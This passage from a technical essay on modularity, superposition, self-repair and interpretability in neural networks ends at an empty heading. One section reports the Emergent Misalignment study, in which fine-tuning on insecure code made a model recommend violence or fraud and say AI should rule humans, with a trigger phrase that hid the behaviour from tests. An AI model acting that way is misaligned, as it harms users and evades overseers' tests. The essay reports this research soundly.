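Many of these studies use the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the training data constrain a network's weights. Suppose a model has two weights, and $x$ and $y$ are small changes to them. If the error rises by $x^2 + y^2$, the changes that raise it by less than $\epsilon$ fill a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ halves the area. If the error rises by $(x+y)^2$ instead, the two changes can cancel. The changes that raise the error by less than $\epsilon$ then fill a strip, and halving $\epsilon$ reduces the strip's area only to 71% of its original size.

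As $\epsilon$ becomes small, the volume of harmless changes shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^\lambda$, apart from a logarithmic factor, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A direction in which the error rises as the fourth power contributes ¼, and one that doesn't affect the error contributes nothing. A high coefficient therefore means that many directions affect the error, though we can't learn from it what those directions do.

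Researchers can't measure this volume directly in a large network. They sample weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$, favouring those with low error, and compute

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average error at } w - \text{error at } w^*\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low error. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the difficulty of choosing these settings. If $n\beta$ is too small, the samples may wander off to a different solution, and if it is large, they barely move and the estimate becomes noisy.

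Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient while training a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages at the points where the curve levelled off. The model first learned which token tends to follow another, and then learned longer common phrases. It formed previous-token heads in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, and settled in the fifth. A second model, with about 50,000 parameters, first learned the best answer that ignores the prompt, then began learning from the prompt, and finally specialised to the training data.

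The word "drives" in the title is stronger than this evidence supports. The study shows that changes in the coefficient coincide with changes in behaviour and internal structure, which is how the abstract describes the result. The researchers also placed the boundaries after training had finished, so the study doesn't test whether the coefficient can predict a new ability.

### Heads that diverge and change roles

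One can also compute the coefficient for a single component by varying only that component's weights. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this for all 16 heads of the same small language model. The curves started out alike and then diverged, and clustering them by shape recovered the types of head the researchers had identified from behaviour. The two induction heads ended with nearly identical coefficients. But when the researchers measured the error on computer code, one had a much higher coefficient than the other, and removing it harmed the model's predictions most on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters.

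So heads that compute in similar ways also develop in similar ways. This helps classify heads, but two heads with differently shaped curves may still depend on each other.

In the study, several heads in the first layer began by predicting simple phrases on their own. Around the end of the third stage, they started to lose this information and then shifted towards passing information to heads in the second layer, which took on more complex phrases. After 8,500 of the 50,000 training steps, removing one of these first-layer heads harmed the prediction of one set of phrases, but at the end of training it mainly harmed the matching of brackets. A second-layer head also specialises in brackets. When Wang, Hoogland and colleagues removed the first-layer heads' contribution to only that head's input, its predictions for nested brackets got worse. This effect appeared at about the time the first-layer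 heads changed roles.

The heads that became previous-token and induction heads had also predicted simple phrases earlier in training. A component labeled "learned early" may therefore have taken on its current role later.

A newer technique tracks how all the heads respond to different kinds of text. A head's susceptibility for a token measures whether small changes to that head's weights affect the prediction of the token more or less than the predictions of other tokens. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) computed susceptibilities for the 16 heads of the small model, which gave each token a list of 16 numbers. During training, the tokens separated into groups by type. Word endings separated from word beginnings, and tokens for spaces and line breaks formed a group that earlier studies had missed. Models trained from four different random starts developed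 much the same arrangement.

But the heads still had much in common. At step 900 a single combination of all the heads accounted for 98.8% of the variation between tokens, and at the end of training it still accounted for 95.2%. The differentiation that researchers follow through training is in the remainder, which grew from about 1.2% to 4.8%. This remainder may matter a lot for particular predictions, but its size doesn't suggest that the heads work independently. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and most of the clusters the researchers checked had a single theme. These are also groups of tokens, so they don't divide the model into parts.

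### A test with a billion parameters

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared measurements like these with ablations in Pythia-1B. They used 154 checkpoints and all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers). The task was to close nested brackets correctly. Using ablation and related methods, they first identified 26 components that do this in five steps, such as encoding each bracket and tracking which ones are still open. Removing the directions that record which brackets are open cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing random directions made little difference.

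In their experiments, a linear classifier could recover nesting depth fairly accurately from the activations before training began, but the distance back to the last open bracket became readable only through training. Information can be present from the start without the model having learned to use it, so when it becomes readable may not show when the model acquired the ability.

For weights near $w^*$, the error is almost a quadratic function of the changes, and a component's estimated coefficient is then

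$$\hat\lambda = \frac12 \sum_i \frac{k\mu_i}{1 + k\mu_i}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, and $k$ depends on the sampling settings. When $k$ is small, the estimate is proportional to the total curvature. When $k$ is large, the estimate is about half the number of directions with substantial curvature. The estimate for the same component can therefore change quite differently over training, depending on the settings.

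Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature tended to match changes in the harm from ablating it, with a median correlation of 0.51. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's curvature with the typical ablation effect across the whole model, the correlation was almost the same (0.50), so most of the agreement reflects a trend that all the components share. It is therefore weak evidence that one can follow a component's development without ablating it. The count of directions was more specific to individual components, but it hardly followed the changes in the 26 components that perform the task (correlation 0.09).

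Changes to a component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the changes in its curvature. Changes in earlier components, which supply its input, accounted for 35%, and changes in later ones, which use its output, accounted for 44%. A component's curvature can therefore rise or fall mainly because the rest of the network is learning, which makes it a poor guide to when that component acquired an ability.

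The coefficient can also help test for coupling. For a quadratic error, a group's coefficient equals the sum of its members' coefficients only if their directions are uncoupled. In the strip example, each weight has a coefficient of ½ when the other is fixed, but the pair also has a coefficient of ½ instead of 1. For the eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B, the group's estimate was just 5.8% below the sum, which suggests weak coupling. But removing all eight together did far more harm than the eight separate removals combined. The heads can compensate for one another, and a measurement based on tiny weight changes largely misses this.

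These results come from one model and one artificial task. With brackets in natural text, the correlation between components' coefficients and the harm from removing them fell from 0.64 to 0.16 at the final checkpoint. Ji and colleagues also found that the usual sampling method moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions, so the samples aren't really local. This is a concern for other large studies that use the usual settings. Researchers have already applied the coefficient and related methods to models with 6.9 and 9 billion parameters.

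### Dependence during learning and dependence in use

Every combination of timing and separation occurs in the examples above.

| | Separate in the finished network | Dependent in the finished network |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned at about the same time** | Two linear patterns of nearly equal strength | First-layer and second-layer heads that together match nested brackets |
| **Learned at different times** | Linear patterns of strength 4 and 1 | Previous-token heads, then induction heads |

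We therefore can't tell from a difference in timing alone whether two abilities are in separate parts. We need other evidence, and it matters whether we are looking for dependence during training or in the finished network. One ability may affect how the network learns another even if the second doesn't need the first afterwards. With the overlapping linear patterns, for example, taking the animal features out of the training data would let the network half learn redness at $3.45\,T$ instead of $3.80\,T$, but we can remove either pattern from the finished network without harming the other.

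Researchers can test for dependence in use by ablating the earlier ability in the finished network. This is the kind of dependence that affects whether they can study a part on its own. Testing for dependence during learning requires another training run, in which they block the earlier ability and check whether the later one still appears at the same point in training. They can block it by deleting the relevant examples from the data, but this might also remove examples that the later ability needs. Holding the relevant heads at zero is more precise, though other heads may then take over their role.

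Both experiments are affordable for small models, but a second training run is usually too expensive for large ones. A record of the order in which components formed can still narrow the search. An induction head that works at step 10,000 can't yet depend on a component that forms at step 20,000, so a researcher can leave that component out when explaining the earlier checkpoint. That component may still matter in the finished model, because the head may have come to depend on it by then.

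## What makes the parts of a trained network depend on one another?

An induction head depends on a previous-token head because the two do one job together. Parts that do unrelated jobs can also affect each other, and researchers are more likely to miss these connections because they have no reason to look for them. The parts may store information along overlapping directions or pass it through the same residual stream. Later parts may behave differently when an earlier one is missing, and training aimed at one behaviour may alter others. To judge how much each mechanism matters, we can use Simon's two propositions, that parts behave independently in the short run and that they influence each other only through aggregates in the long run.

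### Features that share dimensions

When features are in superposition, their directions are not all perpendicular. In the earlier example, three features lie in a plane with directions 120 degrees apart. A later neuron can read a feature's value by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. If each direction has length 1, the dot product of any two directions is $\cos 120^\circ = -0.5$, so activating one feature to a value of 1 gives a reading of −0.5 on each of the others.

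| Values of the three features | Readings | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |

Setting negative readings to zero removes the interference if only one feature is active. If two are active, each lowers the other's reading, and the weaker one may fall to zero. The coupling between features is therefore zero on some inputs and strong on others.

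Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each column of $W$ is one feature's direction. The entry of $W^\top W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is how strongly feature $j$ changes the reading of feature $i$, so this matrix corresponds to the heat flows in Simon's building. When the features were active most of the time, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important of five features at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Storing extra features reduces the error but interference increases it, so superposition lowers the total error when features seldom occur together. It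 never does in a purely linear network, which can't filter out the interference.

Simon's two propositions don't hold for the pentagon. An active feature raises the reading of each of its two neighbours, at 72 degrees, by 0.31 and lowers the reading of each of the two more distant features, at 144 degrees, by 0.81. These effects are immediate, so the features aren't independent even in the short run. The effect on a feature also depends on which others are active, so their total activity is a poor summary.

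In larger toy networks, features often formed small groups, such as triangles or opposite pairs, with each group at right angles to the rest, so features interfered only with others in their own group. This is a very clean kind of modularity, but Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is peculiar to their toy networks.

Real models have far more features, with many overlaps, most of them small. If feature directions were random in a model with 768 dimensions, two of them would typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. With 20 other features active at a value of 1, the interference on any one reading would typically be about 0.16, and with 200 it would be about 0.5. As in the hundred-room building, many weak links add up to a strong one. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that earlier theories of why larger models do better assumed only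 weak superposition, an assumption that may not hold for large language models.

### Interference in a trained transformer

Overlapping features also cause unintended connections. Suppose a layer has learned a weight of 2 from feature A to feature B, and a third feature C overlaps with B by 0.3. Activating A then raises the reading of C by 0.6, even if A and C are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call connections like the one from A to C interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they describe as very preliminary. They suggest that whether researchers can understand a whole model from its weights may depend on whether they can ignore such connections.

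Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They computed the direct weight between every pair of tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in all. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It exists because thousands of tokens share 256 dimensions. If each pair had its own separately trained weight, nothing in training would have made this one large.

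Most of the connections have little effect on the model's predictions. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% with the least effect, the model's error rose by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. The most influential weights improved the predictions, but so did nearly half of a random sample, at least slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of all the weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

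This partly supports near-decomposability, which requires most couplings to be weak. It also requires the strong ones to fall into blocks, which the researchers did not test. They think a better choice of features might leave far fewer weights to explain.

Some overlap may be useful to the model. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows in small networks that when features often occur together, their interference can strengthen the correct reading. For example, if the directions for "snow" and "winter" are 60 degrees apart, activating "snow" gives a reading of 0.5 for "winter", which is often a sensible guess. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a small set of features with human ratings and presents evidence that language models align related features in this way. Removing such overlap as noise would remove part of what the model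 has learned.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) tried to reduce interference by pushing the directions of features towards right angles with one another. As the push was strengthened, a score based on text overlap improved from 0.76 to 0.82 on a dataset about animals but stayed at about 0.89 on one about locations. Making directions more nearly perpendicular therefore doesn't guarantee cleaner interventions.

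### One stream for every layer

Simon allowed one exception to his claim that economies are nearly decomposable. The price of most goods depends mainly on a few other goods and on aggregates such as the average price level, but the consumption sector has strong links to most other sectors. If a car factory lays off its workers, they buy less bread, and bakers lose income even though they never trade with car makers. Simon thought the theory needed only a slight modification to include the consumption sector.

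He didn't apply the exception to neural networks, but the consumption sector is comparable to a transformer's residual stream, through which any layer can affect any later one. The stream is harder to accommodate because it carries more detail. A few totals, such as household income, may describe consumption well enough, but the stream carries hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, and every layer can respond to a different combination of them. The stream can therefore pass on details as well as aggregates, so the second proposition doesn't hold.

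Normalisation is closer to Simon's exception. Before each layer takes its input, and again before the final prediction, most transformers rescale the whole stream. In the common version called RMSNorm, each entry $z_i$ of a vector with $d$ entries becomes

$$\frac{z_i}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j z_j^2},$$

times a fixed learned factor. Apart from constants, this divides the vector by its length. Suppose part A has written 3 units in one direction and part B has written 4 units at right angles to it. The length is 5, so the next layer receives 0.6 from A and 0.8 from B. If A now writes 6 units, the length rises to 7.2 and the contribution from B falls to 0.55, although B has done nothing differently and its direction doesn't overlap with A's.

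This violates the first proposition because the effect on B is immediate, but it is consistent with the second, since B depends on A only through a single number. In a real model, the effect of a single component is usually small. If a component supplies 2% of the stream's squared length, removing it scales up everything else by only about 1%.

Layers can share a channel without each one responding strongly to every other. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one layer at a time in a model with 7 billion parameters. They concluded that layers are "relatively loosely coupled", because a replacement usually affected only a few later layers. They measured only each layer's direct contribution to the score of the most likely next word, so they could have missed other changes in a layer.

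### Parts that make up for a missing part

In the same experiments, McGrath and colleagues found that models partly compensate for an ablation. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated a layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer that had raised the correct answer's score, a later attention layer often raised it more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the score, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

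Self-repair of this kind makes a part look less important than it is. Suppose a layer adds 2 units to the score of the right answer, and when a researcher removes it, later layers make up 70% of the loss. The score then falls by only 0.6 units. Removing a second layer that adds 1 unit and has no backup would lower the score by the full unit. A researcher who ranked the layers by ablation would therefore place the second layer above the first, even though the second contributes half as much.

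Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text, across several families of models. It was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They also found that normalisation causes part of it, possibly 30%. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter, and normalisation then amplifies what is left. When nothing else changes, the change in the right token's score is

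$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalising factors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{direct}$ is the change in the head's own contribution. Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes the factor 2% smaller, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The score changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5$, or −0.21. An ablation would suggest that the head is worth 0.21, less than half its real contribution, although no other component has responded at all.

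*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. On this account, the components that appear to compensate for a missing component were opposing it all along, and removing it ends the opposition. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on. Suppose a core component writes 2 units, a counterweight always writes −0.6 times what the core writes, and a backup writes 1.2 units only when the core writes nothing. Removing the core raises the output of both the counterweight and the backup by 1.2 units.

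| Core's output | Total with the counterweight | Total with the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Removing the core lowers the total by 0.8 whether the model has a counterweight or a backup. Halving the core lowers the total by 0.4 with the counterweight and by 1 with the backup, so partial changes can show which one a model has.

Ahmad and colleagues tried such partial changes in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They moved these core neurons in steps from their normal activation to the one they have on a matching statement with the opposite answer. A later component's contribution to the answer was close to a straight line,

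$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 at the core's normal activation, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite one. The constant "own" is what the component contributes without the core's signal, and $\gamma$ is its coupling to the core. Of 81 later components, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero. It was negative in 52 of them, which makes them counterweights, and positive in the other 16. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted two settings in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

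This is good evidence against a sudden switch for this task, but it is less convincing as a general account of self-repair. Apart from one other task, the researchers studied only components that write words related to truth or falsity. In that other task, in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same law. The straight line also fails outside the normal range of activations. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, compared with a possible 30% in Rushing and Nanda's work. The size of the change may explain the difference, since shifting the activations of one or two neurons probably alters the stream's length much less than replacing a whole attention head does.

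Self-repair violates the first proposition, because later components respond to an ablation within the same forward pass. But if Ahmad and colleagues are right, the coupling is fixed and nearly linear, so a researcher could measure it in the intact model and account for it. The experiment can't test the second proposition, because a single neuron's activation is just one number, with no further detail to pass on.

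### Narrow training with broad effects

The couplings described so far act while a model processes text. Others appear during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples contain no opinions and no advice about anything but code.

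They then asked the model open questions on other topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. On eight questions chosen because they showed the effect well, about 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some recommended violence or fraud, and others said that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gave misaligned answers to the eight chosen questions about 5% of the time.

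Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The broad change therefore seems to come from what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions rather than from the flaws themselves. In another experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when the prompt included a certain phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and almost never without it, so tests that lacked the phrase would have missed the problem.

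Later work in 2025 traced much of the effect to a few shared directions. Researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature, which they called a toxic persona, that became more active after such training. Changing this feature could increase or reduce the misaligned answers. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a misalignment direction in one fine-tuned model and used it to suppress misaligned answers in others trained on different data, including bad medical advice. They could also train a model to give bad medical advice while behaving normally elsewhere, but only by penalising changes to its other behaviour. Without that penalty, fine-tuning more easily produced broad misalignment.

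In a nearly decomposable model, brief training on code should mainly change whatever part writes code. If one pass through 6,000 examples counts as the short run, emergent misalignment violates the first proposition. The shared directions fit the second proposition fairly well, because a single variable accounts for much of the influence that coding examples have on answers about other subjects. Like consumption in Simon's economy, this variable has strong links to many parts at once, and a researcher who looked only at the model's coding ability would have missed it.

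### The argument from complex systems

Some critics, including Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), think looking for parts is a mistake from the start. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components have weak, nonlinear connections and the whole has properties that the components lack. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise start with large patterns of activity.

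They add that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller program could presumably do the same job. A short explanation must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also point to the field's record, citing a study of a 70-billion-parameter model in which researchers spent months finding the components behind a single task. Those components explained the model's behaviour less well after a slight change to the task's format. *The limited upside of interpretability* makes the related argument that the quickest way to predict a complex agent may be to run it, and that only coarse models are likely to work in new situations.

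Interpretability researchers had answered part of this, the argument about size, before Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote. Olah's 2022 *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network to a computer program without its source code. An operating system is also enormous, but engineers can work out what it does because its memory consists of variables they can understand one at a time. Olah expected understanding a network to be at least as hard, and didn't expect a short answer. An explanation by parts, which is also what Simon's approach aims for, can be as long as the system requires, provided that each piece is short.

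Olah also argued that understandable features matter more than modularity, and that they would provide "the ultimate kind of modularity", with each weight understandable as a link between two features. Interference weights are a serious problem for this hope. The weight from "IN" to "utions" makes no sense, even though both tokens are understandable. Olah and colleagues later called interference a possible bottleneck for analysing whole models.

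In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to sceptics in general. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up studying, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because people design a network's architecture and training but not the resulting weights. Potts also concedes that interpretability has no clear success in AI safety yet, and says he would rely mainly on extensive behavioural tests if he had to assess a model's risks today.

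The weather example also doesn't show that no parts exist, as Hendrycks and Hiscott want it to. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because the air in a small region settles quickly and can then be summarised by its temperature and pressure. Both are aggregate variables of the kind Simon described, so the example is a reason to look for parts at the right scale.

### Exact parts and useful parts

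The objection contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a network has no exact parts, because its variables can't be divided into groups that have no effect on each other. This is almost certainly true of large transformers, since normalisation alone links everything in the residual stream and superposition adds many more links. But Simon's argument doesn't require exact parts.

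The evidence is against the other claim, that a network has no useful approximate parts. Turner and colleagues could remove 70% of the connections in their small model with almost no effect on its performance, and McGrath and colleagues found that most layers changed little when another was removed. Directions worked as parts where single neurons failed, both in the recurrent networks that performed several tasks and in the models that became misaligned. In each case, though, a description by parts was accurate only for certain inputs or measures of behaviour.

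Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases is strongest here. Suppose two overlapping features are each active in 1% of texts, independently of each other. They occur together in one text in 10,000, so a test on 1,000 texts has about a 90% chance of including no case where they interfere. A researcher could reasonably conclude that the features are separate, and this would be correct for nearly every text. But someone who wanted to make the model fail could search for the exceptions. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to produce errors. They think researchers can probably ignore interference when studying whether a model's goals are safe, but say this assumption still needs serious scrutiny.

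## What makes a network develop separable parts?

Superposition, the shared residual stream and self-repair all make the parts of a network hard to separate. If separable parts form anyway, something in training must favour them. Simon expected complex systems in general to have separable parts because they are much quicker to build from stable pieces. His argument does not carry over well to gradient descent, so researchers have looked for other pressures, and some have changed the training to force separable parts to form.

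### The two watchmakers

In Simon's parable, Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and telephone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When a call interrupts him, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

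Simon supposed a 1% chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus then finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts, and each interruption costs him about 100 parts' worth of work. Hora has to complete 111 subassemblies per watch, but he finishes nine out of ten at the first attempt and loses about five parts' worth of work when he fails. Simon multiplied the three ratios to estimate Hora's advantage:

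$$\frac{1}{111}\times\frac{100}{5}\times\frac{0.99^{10}}{0.99^{1000}} \approx 4{,}000.$$

The exact advantage is about 2,000, because most of Hora's attempts succeed and so take ten parts' worth of work, not five. Simon advised against taking the number seriously. It matters more that the advantage depends strongly on the interruptions. The table gives the average number of parts each man has to add to finish one watch.

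| Chance of interruption per part | Tempus | Hora | Hora's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 2,000 times |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | Hora is slower |

Gradient descent belongs in the last row. It adjusts all the weights at once, and each step starts from where the previous one ended. An unusual batch may undo a little progress, but a half-trained network never falls back to random weights, so it doesn't need stable subassemblies to preserve its progress.

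Simon's second example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Trying combinations blindly would take about 50 billion billion attempts. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, 500 attempts are enough. The gradient is something like the clicks, since it gives the direction in which to turn every dial. But a dial can click only if its correct setting doesn't depend on the other dials, so the clicking safe is already modular. In a network whose output is $ab$ and whose target is 4, the right value of $a$ is 4 when $b$ is 1 and 2 when $b$ is 2. Gradient descent recalculates every direction at every step, so it can search efficiently even when the parts aren't separate.

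Simon used the watchmakers to answer his own warning that we may overlook systems without separable parts. We need a different reason to expect such parts in trained networks, and researchers have looked for one in the goals, penalties on connections, and the data.

### Goals that change one piece at a time

A change of goal during training can make much of what a network has learned useless. In 2005 Kashtan and Alon tested whether such changes produce modules. They evolved small networks by mutation and selection instead of training them by gradient descent. Each network received an image four pixels wide and two high, and had to report whether the left and right sides both contained certain patterns.

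When the goal was always "left and right", the networks did not develop separable parts. Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal between "left and right" and "left or right" every few rounds. The networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers, and only the final part had to change at each switch.

*Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) describes a project on how to measure modularity and what selects for it. The project began at the AI Safety Camp, with John Wentworth as mentor, and included Lucius Bushnaq, who later worked on parameter decomposition. The team explained the effect by proposing that a modular network has less to relearn. If the module that must change holds 10% of the weights, the search covers a tenth as many dimensions.

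The team defined a change of goal as modular if some pair of networks solves the two goals perfectly and has identical weights outside a single module. A reader objected that networks often have far more weights than they need. If 10% of the weights are enough for either goal, both networks can use only that 10% and leave the other 90% identical and unused. Any change of goal would then count as modular. The team accepted the objection.

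Its attempt to replicate the image experiment mostly failed. Alternating the goals did not make the networks develop separable parts at any mutation rate or population size the team tried. The replication was inexact, because the team used a simpler rule for choosing parents and left out a second experiment with logic circuits. Still, an effect that disappears with such a change is unlikely to be a general law.

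The team suggested that repeating the same switch between goals selects for networks that are good at that one switch, and that a non-modular network might make it even faster than a modular one. They proposed using each goal only once, drawn from a large set of goals that share the same subtasks. They also said their search may have been unable to find the modular solutions.

Another suggestion in the discussion was that separate parts should be easier to train than one tangled whole. The reply was that the optimiser only receives the error of the combined answer, so if one part is right and another is wrong, it may change the part that was right. Hora knows when he has finished a subassembly, but training on the final output alone gives no signal that a part is finished.

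### A cost for connections

In 2013 Clune and colleagues used almost the same image task, but kept the goal fixed and added pressure to use few connections. The networks developed a module for each side of the image only under this pressure. When the researchers then switched the goal once, the modular networks adapted faster. Clune and colleagues concluded that modularity first arises from the pressure to use few connections, and that faster adaptation is a later benefit.

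A small example shows why the kind of penalty matters. Suppose a hidden layer has to pass on two quantities, $m$ and $c$. It can give each quantity its own neuron, or use one neuron for $(m+c)/\sqrt2$ and another for $(m-c)/\sqrt2$.

| | Weights in use | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 4, each of size 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Mixed neurons | 8, each of size 0.71 | 5.7 | 4 |

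In a network like this, a penalty on the number of connections or on their absolute size favours separate neurons for the two quantities. Ordinary weight decay, the penalty developers use most often, penalises the squares of the connection weights and doesn't favour separation.

### The range of the data

Weight decay can also favour separate neurons when activity is penalised too, depending on the data. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly when this happens in a simple network, which is linear except that its activations cannot be negative. The network must encode several varying quantities, called sources, so that it can recover them perfectly, while keeping the squares of its activations and weights small. The encoding is modular if each neuron depends on at most one source.

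Let $\bar s$ be the sources with their averages subtracted, with signs chosen so that no source's lowest value lies further from zero than its highest. The best encoding is modular if and only if every mixture $w$ of two or more sources satisfies

$$\Big(\min_i\, w\cdot \bar s^{(i)}\Big)^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j w_k \langle \bar s_j \bar s_k\rangle \;>\; \sum_j \Big(w_j \min_i \bar s_j^{(i)}\Big)^2.$$

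Here $i$ runs over the examples and the angle brackets denote averages. The first term is the energy a mixed neuron uses for the constant that keeps it above zero, and the second adjusts for correlation between the sources. The right side is the energy that separate neurons would use for their constants.

Suppose two sources range from −1 to 1, and there are two data sets of four equally common points. The separate encoding uses the neurons $s_1 + 1$ and $s_2 + 1$. The mixed encoding uses $(s_1+s_2+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2+b)/\sqrt2$, with the smallest $b$ that keeps both nonnegative. The sum of the squared weights is the same in both encodings, so only the activity differs.

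| Data points | $b$ | Activity of separate neurons | Activity of mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The sources are uncorrelated in both data sets. In the first, both sources can be at their lowest at once, so a mixed neuron needs a large constant. In the second, this never happens, and mixing saves energy. Even correlated sources can have a modular encoding, as long as all four corners occur. If the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) make up 90% of the first data set, the correlation is 0.8, but separate neurons still use 4 units of activity and mixed neurons use 6.

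Dorrell and colleagues confirmed the condition in simulations, including one where removing a single data point turned a modular encoding into a mixed one. They also tested nonlinear networks, which the proof doesn't cover. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report both the region the pixel was in and its position within that region. With penalties on weights and activity, separate hidden neurons encoded the two answers. Removing extreme combinations of region and position from the data made neurons mix the two, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Adding correlation while keeping the full range disrupted the separation less than removing the extreme combinations did.

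We can't apply this theory directly to a transformer's residual stream, because its entries can be negative and usually aren't penalized for being large. The theory also concerns single neurons, the strictest of the three levels that Saha and colleagues distinguished. The mixed encoding in the table is a rotation of the separate one, so a researcher could still separate the two sources by rotating the axes. Range may therefore have more effect on whether the parts line up with neurons than on whether the parts exist.

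### Training on separate piles of text

Training data is already largely divided by language, because most documents use only one. This may be why Armstrong and colleagues found separate neurons for languages but not for school subjects. Developers can also divide the text by subject, train a separate network on each subject and join the networks afterwards. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) cites Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo as examples.

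Parts trained this way can't depend on each other before the merger, because they have never been in the same network. But someone has to choose the subjects and label the text, and a question that needs both chemistry and law doesn't fit under a single subject. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed subjects make the model less flexible and limit its overall performance.

### Penalising distance

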